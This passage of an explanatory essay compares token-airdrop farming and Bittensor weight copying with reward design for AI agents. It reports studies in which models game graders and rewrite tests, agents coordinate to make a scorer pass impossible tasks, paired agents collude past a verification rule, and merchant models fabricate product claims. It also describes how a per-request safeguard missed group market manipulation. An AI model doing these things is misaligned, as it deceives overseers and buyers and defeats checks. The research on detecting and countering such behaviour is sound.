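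Farmers can also buy part of a reputation by spending in the game or purchasing Axies. Sky Mavis may not mind, since the money goes to its treasury or supports the price of Axies, and it wants both. Community badges are more worrying, because a bot can often imitate participation with very little effort.

#### Has it reduced the number of bots?

The first reports of success concerned the token's price. DL News' *Axie Infinity token jumps 123% as game devs push major rewards change* reports that AXS rose by 123 per cent after the announcement on 14 January. The rise is not evidence about bots, because most of it came before the new rewards could have changed anyone's behaviour. DL News attributes it to investors' expectation that fewer new tokens would reach the market. The game had paid out about 10 million AXS in 2025. Sky Mavis also mentioned a "short squeeze" in South Korea, in which traders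 who have bet on a lower price have to buy the token, which pushes its price up.

Figures on the number of bots since January 2026 are hard to find, and the announcements include none from before the change. A useful test would compare the number of reward-earning accounts showing automated behaviour, and their share of rewards, before and after 21 January. A fall in active accounts would not be enough to show that bots had declined, since discouraged scholars may have left too.

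### Making each account cost more

Another approach is to charge for every account. In this invented example, an airdrop pays $100 per account and a farmer wants ten accounts.

| Requirement | Honest user with one account | Farmer with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of $20 | $20 | $200 |
| Deposit of $1,000 for a year, when savings earn 5% | $50 | $500 |
| Proof of personhood, when another person's identity rents for $30 | Time and some privacy | $270, plus the same time and privacy |

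The farmer would earn $1,000 and still make a profit in every row. Any fee, deposit or other cost that is the same for farmers and honest users would deter honest users too if it were large enough to deter the farmer. The deposit also excludes people without $1,000 to spare, while a farmer with $10,000 can pay it ten times, or reuse a single $1,000 if the deposits do not overlap.

LayerZero's charge was even less useful against farmers. To claim their tokens, people had to give $0.10 per ZRO to a fund for Ethereum's developers. A farmer with 1,000 ZRO paid $100 whether the tokens were in one account or forty. At $4.40 per token, the charge took about 2 per cent of everyone's reward. LayerZero presented it as a way for recipients to show long-term commitment, but anyone planning to sell immediately had just as much reason to pay. The Block reported that when a critic called it a tax, Pellegrino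 replied that anyone who did not want to donate could choose not to claim.

#### Deposits that people can lose

A deposit deters more if the project keeps it when it detects a Sybil. With a reward R and a deposit D, farming one more account pays, ignoring other costs, only if

(1 − p)·R > p·D

If the chance of detection is 10 per cent and the reward is $100, the deposit has to be at least $900 to remove a farmer's expected profit. A deposit makes a mediocre detector much more effective, because a farmer who gets caught loses money as well as the reward. It also makes the detector's errors more harmful. If the project wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest users, the average loss across all honest users is only $9, but each flagged user loses $900. A project that takes deposits therefore needs a better appeals process than one that only withholds rewards.

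#### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a living human who has not already registered another account. A project might check identity documents, scan people's eyes or faces, or ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. Some systems can confirm that someone is unique without revealing their identity to the project.

Its main advantage is making a second account much more expensive than the first. In the table, the farmer gives up only if renting an identity costs $100, but honest users never have to rent one. None of the other requirements separates the two groups this way.

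Identity checks also create problems for honest users. Some have no documents, cannot reach a scanner or have good reason to keep their financial activity secret. A leak of biometric data is more serious than a stolen password because people cannot replace their eyes. And if the system wrongly flags somebody as already registered, that person may lose access to every project that relies on it.

A proof of personhood also shows only that a person registered the account, not who controls it now. Axie owners got round a limit of one account per person by recruiting scholars, and an airdrop farmer could similarly pay strangers to verify accounts and hand over the keys. The price depends on the lowest payment anyone will accept, which may be far below the reward. Personhood checks therefore work best when people have to repeat them, or when the account holds something its owner would not want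 to give a stranger.

### Where the new rules stop

Almost every remedy described here creates another rule that somebody can game. Farmers can make their transactions irregular to mislead a detector, informers can submit careless lists to earn bounties, and players can collect badges to lower a fee. Redesign can still help, because the new rule may be much more expensive to game than the old one.

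This process can end in two ways without anyone having to identify farmers perfectly. Farming stops if the cheapest way of satisfying the rule costs as much as the reward, but honest users will also stop unless they can qualify more cheaply, for example by being real people or using the service anyway. The process can also end if the cheapest way of satisfying the rule gives the designer what the reward was for. For example, a bot operator who buys and keeps enough Axies to earn a good conversion rate is to some extent a customer of Sky Mavis.

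Projects can also let people make the final decision. The LayerZero Foundation reserved the right to judge reports at its "sole discretion", and farmers cannot optimise against a person's judgement as precisely as they can against a formula. But participants then have to trust the judges, who may be biased or overworked. LayerZero received 30,000 appeals within hours, which would have taken 2,500 hours to read at five minutes each. If appeals or accusations are free to submit, anyone can overwhelm the reviewers, so a project that relies on judgement may still need a bond or another rule to limit submissions.

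A snapshot can end the contest for only one round. LayerZero planned to distribute more tokens every 12 months for three years. Informers had posted their methods on a public website, so before the next distribution any farmer who escaped in 2024 could read how others had been caught.

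## Which lessons carry over to reward design for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an engineer chooses a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes behavior that earned a high reward more likely. The reward is usually a proxy, as it is in an airdrop. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once and often share one reward for their joint result. The credit problem is that this shared reward does not show how much each agent contributed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that an agent that does little, or harms the result, gets the same training signal as its partner. According to *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), "lazy agents" that rely on others are a persistent problem in both older systems and teams of language models.

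One could argue from token farmers to such agents as follows:

1. Farmers respond to what a rule pays for, not to what its designer intended.
2. Trained agents do the same.
3. The conditions that made gaming cheap in token economies are also present in training.
4. We should therefore expect similar failures in training.

### How well the premises hold

Farmers followed the payoff as a population, even though many of them, including some at Hop, guessed the rule wrong. Selection and imitation made up for their mistakes.

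Training involves a similar kind of selection. In the common method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If one attempt happens to use an exploit that scores well, the exploit becomes more common, whether or not the model has learned the rule behind it. The closest match for a population of farmers is therefore the many attempts made by a single model.

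There is good evidence that trained agents do what earns reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) recounts a classic case in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly instead of finishing the race. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares sibling language models on identical tasks and finds that further reinforcement learning is associated with substantially more exploitation of the grader. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models learning to code could rewrite the tests that judged them. They tried this unprompted, failed, returned to honest solutions for a while, and later learned to do it successfully. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI coordinated to try to make the scorer pass impossible tasks.

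In these cases, a reward can affect a model in two ways. During training, it changes the model itself. Afterwards, the model can read about a reward in its instructions or memory and act on it without being changed. The second process is closer to what farmers do, and evidence about one process is only indirect evidence about the other.

The premise about cheap gaming is only partly true.

| Condition | Token economy | Training |
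|---|---|---|
| An automatic rule pays for a proxy | Yes | Usually |
| Another attempt costs little | Usually | Yes, since training consists of repeated attempts |
| Another identity costs little | Often | No, since the engineer assigns identities |
| Anyone can join | Yes | No |
| The designer sees little of what agents do | Yes, mainly transactions | No, since the engineer can usually record every message and action |

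### What training lacks

A training reward is a number in a calculation, so nobody can sell it, it has no price, and an engineer can hand out any amount of it. Training therefore has no equivalent of the inflation that ruined Axie Infinity's economy, or of remedies that make a reward harder to sell, such as bonded tokens.

An engineer also decides how many agents take part, so newcomers cannot keep arriving until their total spending on competing for the reward pool almost equals the pool itself. If an exploit appears, the engineer can stop the run, restore an earlier version of the model and start again with a different rule. A token project cannot take back what people have already claimed and sold. Mistakes in training therefore do much less harm, provided that somebody notices them. The coding models that returned to honest solutions before they learned to cheat might well have passed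 an inspection halfway through training.

Airdrops attract people who are unusually willing to game them, because farmers choose to take part for the money. A model does not choose its training, so the proportion of farmers in an airdrop does not indicate how many agents will game a reward. However, small token programmes were protected because people ignored rewards too small to be worth the effort, and training lacks this protection. GRPO divides an attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, so a difference of a hundredth of a point can influence the model about as much as a difference of ten points.

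Language models also have norms from earlier training, such as following explicit instructions. Only the reward could lead the boat race agent to finish, whereas a language model may avoid an exploit that would raise its reward because its instructions forbid it. This could make a large difference, depending on how long the norms last when breaking them earns more reward.

After these corrections, engineers should still expect agents to find easy actions that raise the proxy, much as traders padded their trading volume. But engineers have little reason to expect inflation, Sybil accounts or a rush of entrants unless the agents earn real money or can create copies of themselves.

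### Failures that need several agents

Some problems of having multiple agents remain even when their number is fixed. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the taxonomy of Goodhart effects that Manheim and Garrabrant devised. It defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could do well in some circumstances harms its own outcome because of what other agents do, whether or not any of them is malicious. Profitable wash trading benefits the trader, so it fits this definition only if we count the designer as one of the agents.

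Each of his five kinds of failure has a rough counterpart in a token economy.

| Failure | What happens | Token counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate | Axie players earning SLP until it lost most of its value |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals could be compatible | Traders spending nearly a whole reward pool on fees |
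| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits gaps in another's model of the system | Farmers predicting a project's criteria from earlier airdrops |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An agent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | Sybil accounts and false volume |
| Goal co-option | An agent takes control of a system that another relies on | Hacking, which is not gaming |

A model of accidental steering shows why testing agents separately can mislead. Each agent raises its own variable, and everyone benefits from the total until it passes a threshold, after which everyone loses. With three agents and a threshold of 10, everyone benefits if each chooses 3, for a total of 9. If each chooses 4, every agent's own measure improves, but the total of 12 passes the threshold. No agent could have caused this failure alone by choosing 4. Manheim's real example is a pair of simple pricing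 bots on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

Manheim adds that rewarding agents for certain behaviour can create or magnify any of these failures. His paper offers definitions and toy models, so engineers can use it to learn what to look for but not to estimate how often each failure will occur.

### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

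David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a solution to the credit problem in 1999. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, they look for private rewards that are both factored and learnable. A reward is factored if the whole system benefits whenever the agent's reward rises. It is learnable if it depends mainly on the agent's own actions, so that the agent can find out which of them helped. A shared reward is factored, but an agent in a large team can hardly detect its own effect on it. What Wolpert and Tumer called "wonderful life utility", and most researchers now call the difference reward, has both properties. In its simplest form it is

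Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all without i)

When agent i changes its action, the second term stays the same, so Dᵢ rises or falls by exactly as much as G. The subtraction also removes some of the noise that other agents add, as *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains.

In an invented marketplace, honest customers trade $100,000 worth of goods and gain $5,000 in benefit, while a wash trader adds $50,000 of volume. If G is the real value of the trading, the formula gives the wash trader nothing, because customers gain $5,000 with or without the wash trader, so D is zero. But if the designer uses volume for G, the total is $150,000 with the wash trader and $100,000 without, so D is $50,000. If the wash trading takes place between two accounts, removing either one cancels all the trades between them, so each earns credit for the full $50,000.

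A difference reward therefore solves the credit problem but not the problem of choosing the right goal. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove the stronger result that subtracting a baseline from the shared reward doesn't change the average direction in which the training signal moves an agent, provided the baseline doesn't depend on that agent's own output. The only possible advantage of such a signal is less noise. When G is a bad proxy, less noise helps the agents game G sooner.

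#### What happens when an agent splits

If an agent splits into parts a and b, its total difference reward changes by

G(all) − G(all without a) − G(all without b) + G(all without a and b)

The change is positive if the parts complement each other and negative if they can replace each other, which is the reverse of the earlier result for airdrops. The table shows each of the four airdrop rules applied to everyone's combined activity, assuming one agent supplies all 100 units.

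| G for total activity x | One agent | Four equal parts, difference reward | Four accounts, airdrop paying each separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Square root: 10√x | 100 | 54 | 200 |
| Capped: 4x, up to 100 | 100 | 0 | 400 |
| Square: x²/100 | 100 | 175 | 25 |

Under the cap, any three of the four parts reach the maximum, so removing any one changes nothing and no part gets credit. Under the square rule, each part makes the others more productive and gets credit for doing so.

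Rewarding each account for the difference it made would be hard in an airdrop. The project would have to know what would have happened without each account, and when contributions complement each other, it would owe more in total than the value they created. Both problems are less serious in training, because an engineer can rerun a task without one agent and issuing rewards takes no money. But the reruns take computing power, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* says such methods require a lot of computation for agents that produce long texts.

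#### Being chosen and being useful

Ben-Gal and Tong also analyse systems in which several models answer a question and a router picks one answer. Rewarding only the model that gave the chosen answer seems natural. In their example, the router chooses agent 1 with 80 per cent probability and agent 2 otherwise, and a correct answer is worth 1.

| Who is right | Agent 1's average reward if only the chosen agent earns it | Agent 1's difference reward |
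|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both agents are right, the system would do equally well without agent 1, but agent 1 earns 0.8 because it replaced agent 2. Rewarding only the chosen agent thus encourages agents to take the router's selections from one another, as wash traders take shares of a fixed pool from honest traders. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the resulting bias equals the reward an agent displaces from its competitors.

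They then trained small language models on school mathematics problems. With nine agents, training with a contribution signal based on removing one agent was faster than with a shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, they found no difference between the signals. This fits the theory, since a larger team produces more noise for the subtraction to remove. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that another method, which uses a shared reward, does not directly address free-riding.

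### Agents that learned to avoid tax

An older experiment let the designer learn along with the agents. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated economies of four or ten agents that gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Each simulation lasted ten tax years. A planner set tax rates at the start of each year and shared the revenue equally among the agents. The agents learned to maximise their own after-tax income minus the burden of their work, while the planner learned to maximise a measure of social welfare.

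High earners learned to game the tax by concentrating their income in certain years. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 20 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total tax, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 50 + 20 = 70. If the two rates are swapped, the steady earner pays 40 and the uneven earner pays 70, so concentrating income raises the tax. Zheng and colleagues did not observe this gaming under a progressive schedule modelled on US federal taxes. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports it under the learned schedule and the Saez tax, a schedule from economic theory, both of which had lower top rates.

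The planner did well despite the gaming. With four agents, its taxes scored 8 per cent higher than the Saez tax on one measure of welfare and 12 per cent higher on another, equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. A designer should therefore not reject a rule merely because agents game it, since a rule that eliminates gaming may serve the goal less well.

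The planner had advantages that token designers lack. It could try a huge number of rules, and its reward was the welfare measure itself, which the simulation could calculate exactly. It also faced agents with limited options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen welfare measure and on agents not responding in ways outside the simulation's list of actions. These agents could not, for instance, open a second account or hide a house.

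### Collusion that outlasted its reward

More recent experiments test whether language models follow a rule when breaking it earns more reward. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents each check a piece of code and then judge each other's work. Their instructions allow them to accept a partner's work only after receiving its complete log. Each log is at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents have only two rounds of messages, with a limit of 200 characters per message, so they can follow the rule only by rejecting the work. However, each verdict that matches whether the partner's work was correct earns 10 points. Because the work is usually correct, accepting it earns more points on average.

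Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents accept without the logs. The instructions forbid what the reward encourages, so this is not quite gaming as defined earlier. Cahyono acknowledges that the first acceptances are also fairly sensible, since nobody could satisfy the rule.

He tested three models. For each, he saved 15 histories at the point where both agents had accepted for the second time. He then resumed each history under different conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

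| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, with a notice to the agents | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate pairs that never had a reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

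Pairs that never had a reward always followed the rule, so the models' norms held at first and the reward weakened them. If p is the chance that the partner's work is right, accepting under the penalty was worth 10p − 10 points, which is never more than zero, while rejecting was worth 10(1 − p), which is never less than zero. Most pairs still went on accepting, so they were not simply following the payoff, though they had only four episodes to notice that the incentive had changed.

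Farmers seem to behave differently, since activity on LayerZero collapsed after the qualifying period ended. Farmers spend money and time on farming, whereas a language model loses nothing by repeating a habit recorded as successful in its memory. Such a model may therefore continue a rewarded behaviour after the reward is removed.

Replacing one of the agents did not solve the problem either. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the pair often began colluding again. They did so within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

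Two interventions worked in all three models. The first was wiping both agents' memory, which ended the collusion, though a partial wipe usually did not. The second was making the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the message limit, told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work. The colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases.

These rates probably overstate how persistent collusion is in general, because Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. The main results also come from one kind of task, with agents that kept a full transcript of their past. An agent that stores only a summary might behave differently.

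### Rewarding the evidence instead of the outcome

Luo, Fu and colleagues used a version of the same game to train agents not to collude. Their untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, did about 87 per cent of its tasks correctly. An agent that rejected its partner's work for lack of a log therefore usually learned that its verdict had been wrong. They first show that it is difficult to solve this by penalising agents for accepting faulty work. Suppose a verdict earns 1 point if it matches the quality of the work and loses 1 if it doesn't, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ points. Accepting without evidence then pays unless λ is at least

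(4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The penalty has to be about 11 points when p is 87 per cent and 36 points when p is 95 per cent. The less often a penalty applies, the larger it has to be, as with a deposit that a farmer forfeits only if caught, and here competent partners make it apply less often.

The new reward instead depended on whether the log had arrived. With the complete log, a correct verdict earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Without it, accepting always lost 1 point and rejecting earned 0, so rejecting was better than accepting for any value of p. An agent did best by obtaining the log and judging correctly. The agents still saw the old, misleading feedback during the game, and only the training algorithm used the new reward.

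After 192 training games, the share of episodes on new tasks that involved collusion fell from 65 to 1 per cent. The agents' success at their own tasks hardly changed, at 86.5 per cent compared with 87. A trained agent also kept to the rule when its partner was untrained. It accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for untrained agents paired with each other. So training can strengthen a norm enough to withstand a reward that contradicts it, at least in the game it was designed for.

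The method relies on software that can check whether the evidence arrived, which token designers usually lacked. It also needed a second reward to protect the agents' performance on their own tasks. After four rounds of training, their success rate on those tasks was 80.8 per cent without that reward and 86.7 per cent with it. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each additional reward component is something else the model can exploit.

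### Bittensor: paying graders for agreement

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays tokens for machine-learning work, combines the two settings. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the network had 128 subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or images, and that its token, TAO, had a market value of $3.4 billion. In each subnet, "miners" perform the task and "validators" score the miners. The network gives 41 per cent of a subnet's new tokens to its miners, 41 per cent to its validators and 18 per cent to its owner.

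Bittensor cannot directly check whether a validator's scores are accurate, so it pays validators according to how much TAO they have staked and how closely their scores match the median score, weighted by stake. Agreement with the median is a proxy for careful evaluation, but a validator can achieve perfect agreement by copying the median instead of doing the evaluation.

Suppose the median score for each of two miners is 0.5. An honest validator who has tested both reports 0.6 and 0.4. The network lowers any score above the median to the median, leaving 0.5 and 0.4, a total of 0.9. A copier reports 0.5 for both and keeps the full 1.0 without testing anything. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) confirms that some validators were copying others' scores for equal or greater credit. Taostats' *Weight Copying* adds that new validators face particular pressure to copy because they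 need good returns to attract stake from other holders.

#### Hiding the scores

Bittensor keeps the scores public so that anyone can check that payments are fair, according to its *commit reveal* documentation. To limit copying, it delays publication. In the 2024 design, validators first submit a cryptographic fingerprint that commits them to their scores without showing them, and reveal the scores later, so copiers can see only old scores.

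Opentensor simulated this on 30 subnets with an artificial validator that always copied the latest visible consensus. With delays of up to about a day, copying became less profitable than being the median validator on 20 subnets but not on the other 10. Even on those 20, copiers had a reason to continue. A validator keeps 18 per cent of what other people's stake earns, so a copier benefits from giving up the role only if its returns fall below 82 per cent of the median, which did not happen on any subnet. Longer delays also slow the evaluation of new miners.

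An improved version, with encrypted scores, launched in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, states that the feature makes copying "impossible", but adds that nothing can prevent copying if the ranking of miners hardly changes, because old scores stay accurate. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking company's claim in 2025 that copiers and honest validators were earning almost the same returns. If so, copying may still be profitable, since copiers avoid the cost of evaluation.

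It is harder to tell whether Bittensor rewards good work overall. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets up to February 2025, just before the network changed how it values subnets. Within subnets, the correlation between miners' rewards and their stake was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for their performance scores. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards stake much more than quality. However, they measure validators' performance by agreement with the median, which copiers maximise. Those same validators score the miners, so the low correlation for miners is also uncertain evidence about quality.

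#### When models grade other models

The same weakness could appear wherever engineers reward AI graders for agreeing with one another. Engineers can address it more easily than Bittensor can, by hiding each grader's answers from the others and including some cases whose correct answers are already known. Opentensor suggests such occasional tests for validators too, with penalties that grow as the tests become rarer. If skipping an evaluation saves one unit of effort, one case in 50 is a test, and graders always fail tests they haven't worked on, each failure must carry a penalty of at least 50 units to cancel the gain from skipping.

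## AI agents as buyers and sellers: what experiments and payment records show

In an agentic market, AI agents search, negotiate, buy or sell for themselves or for a principal, the person or company they represent. No one runs all of these agents, whereas an engineer who trains several AI graders runs them all and can hide each one's answers from the others. Market agents may also work for rivals and handle real money. As in token economies, their owners can often open more accounts, and newcomers can enter whenever trading is profitable.

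Reports about such markets often confuse three things:

- People game a market with scripts. The software follows fixed steps, and the cheating is the person's idea.
- People tell AI agents to cheat. The agents may choose the wording and timing, but somebody else chose the aim.
- AI agents cheat without being told to, because it helps them meet a goal such as making sales.

The first is ordinary farming, even if the market was built for AI. The second shows what agents could do for a dishonest owner. Only the third shows how agents respond to an incentive when nobody has asked them to abuse it.

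### Payment records

The best public record of software buying things comes from x402, a standard for automatic payments that launched in May 2025. According to Visa, the name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers set aside in 1997. When a program asks a server for something, such as data, the server replies with code 402 and a price. The program signs a payment and repeats the request. A service called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain and pays the network fee. Nearly all the money moves in USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar.

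Someone with two accounts can game this for free by passing the same cent back and forth, because the standard charges no fee and the facilitator pays for gas. The reward is less clear than it was at LooksRare. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, suggests that a project might use bots to make itself look busy.

Artemis sorts x402 transactions into "real" and "gamed". According to Four Pillars, gamed transactions averaged 63.94 per cent of the total between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and reached 90.21 per cent on one day. Artemis keeps its method secret to stop projects from evading it, so outsiders cannot check it.

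One episode suggests that Artemis's filter misses some artificial payments, or at least that they are hard to tell from real ones. In the second half of January 2026, 30 new wallets made 91.8 per cent of the 2.1 million x402 payments that Four Pillars counted on Polygon, a low-fee network. Almost every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address, which collects fees for a platform that sells data to AI agents. The wallets started together, made nearly equal numbers of payments and slowed down together on 1 February. Artemis classed about 2.2 million Polygon transactions from those two weeks as real, so its filter must have accepted most of these payments. The 30 wallets could have been customers, a large test or bots run to inflate the figures, and Four Pillars does not choose between these explanations.

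#### Audits from 2026

Estimates of x402's size differ widely because they count different things. Visa reports $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions up to 21 April 2026, after Artemis removed the wash trading and testing it could identify. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an audit for the compliance company TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions through known facilitators since May 2025. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment on five networks that used the same kind of signature as x402, including payments that had nothing to do with it. A single contract for moving USDC between blockchains accounted for 88 per cent of the $2.59 billion.

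Hodge then estimated how much of the money came from agents. He removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Under a permissive test, he counted as an agent any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have joined a public register of agents or bought from more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6 to 7.5 per cent of the remaining money, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million in 16 months.

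Bitquery found two loops that together made up 83 per cent of the payments it attributes to agents, which it defines as software that pays tiny sums without a person's approval. On Base, one wallet paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, almost three times a second, at about 0.7 cents a payment. On Polygon, 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent went to the address that Four Pillars had examined in January.

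Both loops look like self-dealing, but a busy customer with one supplier would look much the same. The Base wallet paid 183,820 different prices, as a customer billed by usage might. But a wash trader can also vary prices at random, and an honest agent may buy one service at a fixed price all day. Hodge acknowledges that his tests would misclassify such an agent as a script.

Shared funding, a strong sign of fake users in airdrops, can mislead here too. Twenty wallets relayed nine out of ten payments on Base, and one address had funded all twenty wallets in identical instalments. These wallets were facilitators delivering other people's payments, so having the same owner doesn't make them fake customers.

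A ledger cannot show whether a language model or a simple script signed a payment, whether the same person controlled both the paying and receiving accounts, or whether the buyer used what it bought. People running scripts could have produced all the suspicious activity on x402. The records are therefore good evidence that headline volume overstates real commerce, but they don't show that AI agents have started gaming markets on their own.

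### Agents told to cheat

In an experiment, researchers know what the agents are and what instructions they received. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. Buyers saw descriptions, prices and reputations, but learned a car's true quality only after paying. One dishonest seller controlled 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 seller identities and advertised poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each identity.

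A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a false identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the dishonest seller replaced it with a new identity, which started at 0.8. Switching therefore improved the seller's reputation immediately and without penalty.

Gemini 3 Flash ran all the sellers, and the researchers tested three models as buyers. The dishonest seller took less than 5 per cent of all revenue with three false identities and 10 to 17 per cent with nine. Each identity brought in no more than about 2 per cent in either case, so the fraud was unconvincing, but the seller's total share grew with the number of identities. The fraud also harmed the wider market by making buyers wary, and bids fell from about ten per round to six.

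When the researchers told buyers to check whether price, description and reputation matched, the dishonest seller's share of revenue fell by roughly 30 per cent in the setting with six false identities. Buyers already had the information they needed to tell sellers apart, since honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations and the false identities scored 0.4 to 0.5. The study ran each setting only three times. Because the researchers supplied the dishonest seller's strategy, the study shows that a seller can profit from splitting into several identities in a market of agents, but not that a model would devise this strategy without instruction.

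Sellers can also exploit buyers' habits without lying. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for and ordered from businesses' agents. The best models came close to the optimal outcome for customers when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A seller would therefore do better to spend money on speed than on quality. This is a proxy failure, because the buyer's choice is meant to reward quality.

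#### Harm spread over several requests

In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied whether a safeguard that checks one financial request at a time can stop manipulation by a group. In each of eight runs, ten agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 traded on a simulated exchange for 72 cycles. The researchers gave them roles such as promoter, large investor and small trader, and told some to manipulate the market. In four of the runs, another language model judged each request before it reached the exchange, and could allow it, block it, or let it proceed but flag it for later attention.

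The judge flagged 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible misconduct but blocked only 503 of them, or 17.5 per cent. It was strictest with requests that looked suspicious by themselves. Where the suspected misconduct depended on several agents acting together, it blocked 11.2 per cent. In one run it blocked four consecutive attempts by an agent to sell an asset, then flagged the next attempt without blocking it, and by the end of that cycle the agent had none of the asset left.

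The 17.5 per cent can't be read as a detection rate, because the same judge decided what looked like misconduct and what to do about it, so nobody knows how many of the requests were harmful. The study also did not test a safeguard that had access to messages between agents. Still, a check that keeps no record of past requests cannot detect a pattern that spans them. Wash trading on Polymarket was similarly hard to detect, since a single trade looked normal and the pattern appeared only in the network of wallets.

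### Merchants that lied without being told to

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of unprompted cheating. The researchers built a marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands and had language models write the product listings. Each model had access to some of a product's true features and to its rivals' listings. The researchers counted a claim as fabricated if the product's full record did not support it.

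Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) fabricated 63 to 80 per cent of the claims they added, despite instructions to be honest. None of six wordings of the honesty instruction stopped the fabrication. The most effective one warned about damage to the seller's reputation, but it reduced fabrication only in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which still fabricated 48 and 43 per cent of their added claims when under pressure to win sales.

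The fabrications were unprompted in the sense that nobody told the models to lie, but the prompts did press them to win or to match their rivals. Some fabrications may also have been careless guesses about features the model could not see. All four models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, so these rates may not apply to current agents. The sellers did have an incentive to lie, because models acting as buyers, when shown an honest listing and a copy with one false feature added, chose the false one at least 80 per cent of the time.

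#### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace usually cannot check every claim, so Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only customer complaints. If r is a seller's reputation between 0 and 1, and D is the share of customers who complain, the seller loses

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Even honest sellers receive some complaints, so the penalty applies only when the complaint rate exceeds a threshold τ, which the researchers set at 7.5 per cent. An honest seller loses nothing if 5 per cent of customers complain by mistake. The constant c sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations, because customers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely and complain less often when misled. With λ at 3.6, the penalty for a given excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation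 of zero.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a strong penalty without a threshold. Dishonest sellers lost reputation and therefore customers, which protected buyers even if the sellers kept lying.

The models kept lying, and the penalty alone hardly changed what they wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers used a short note, after each fall in a merchant's score, to tell the merchant to reconsider whatever might have reduced its reputation and sales, without mentioning honesty. When the merchants kept this note in memory, the fabrication rate fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A generic note at the same moments had almost no effect.

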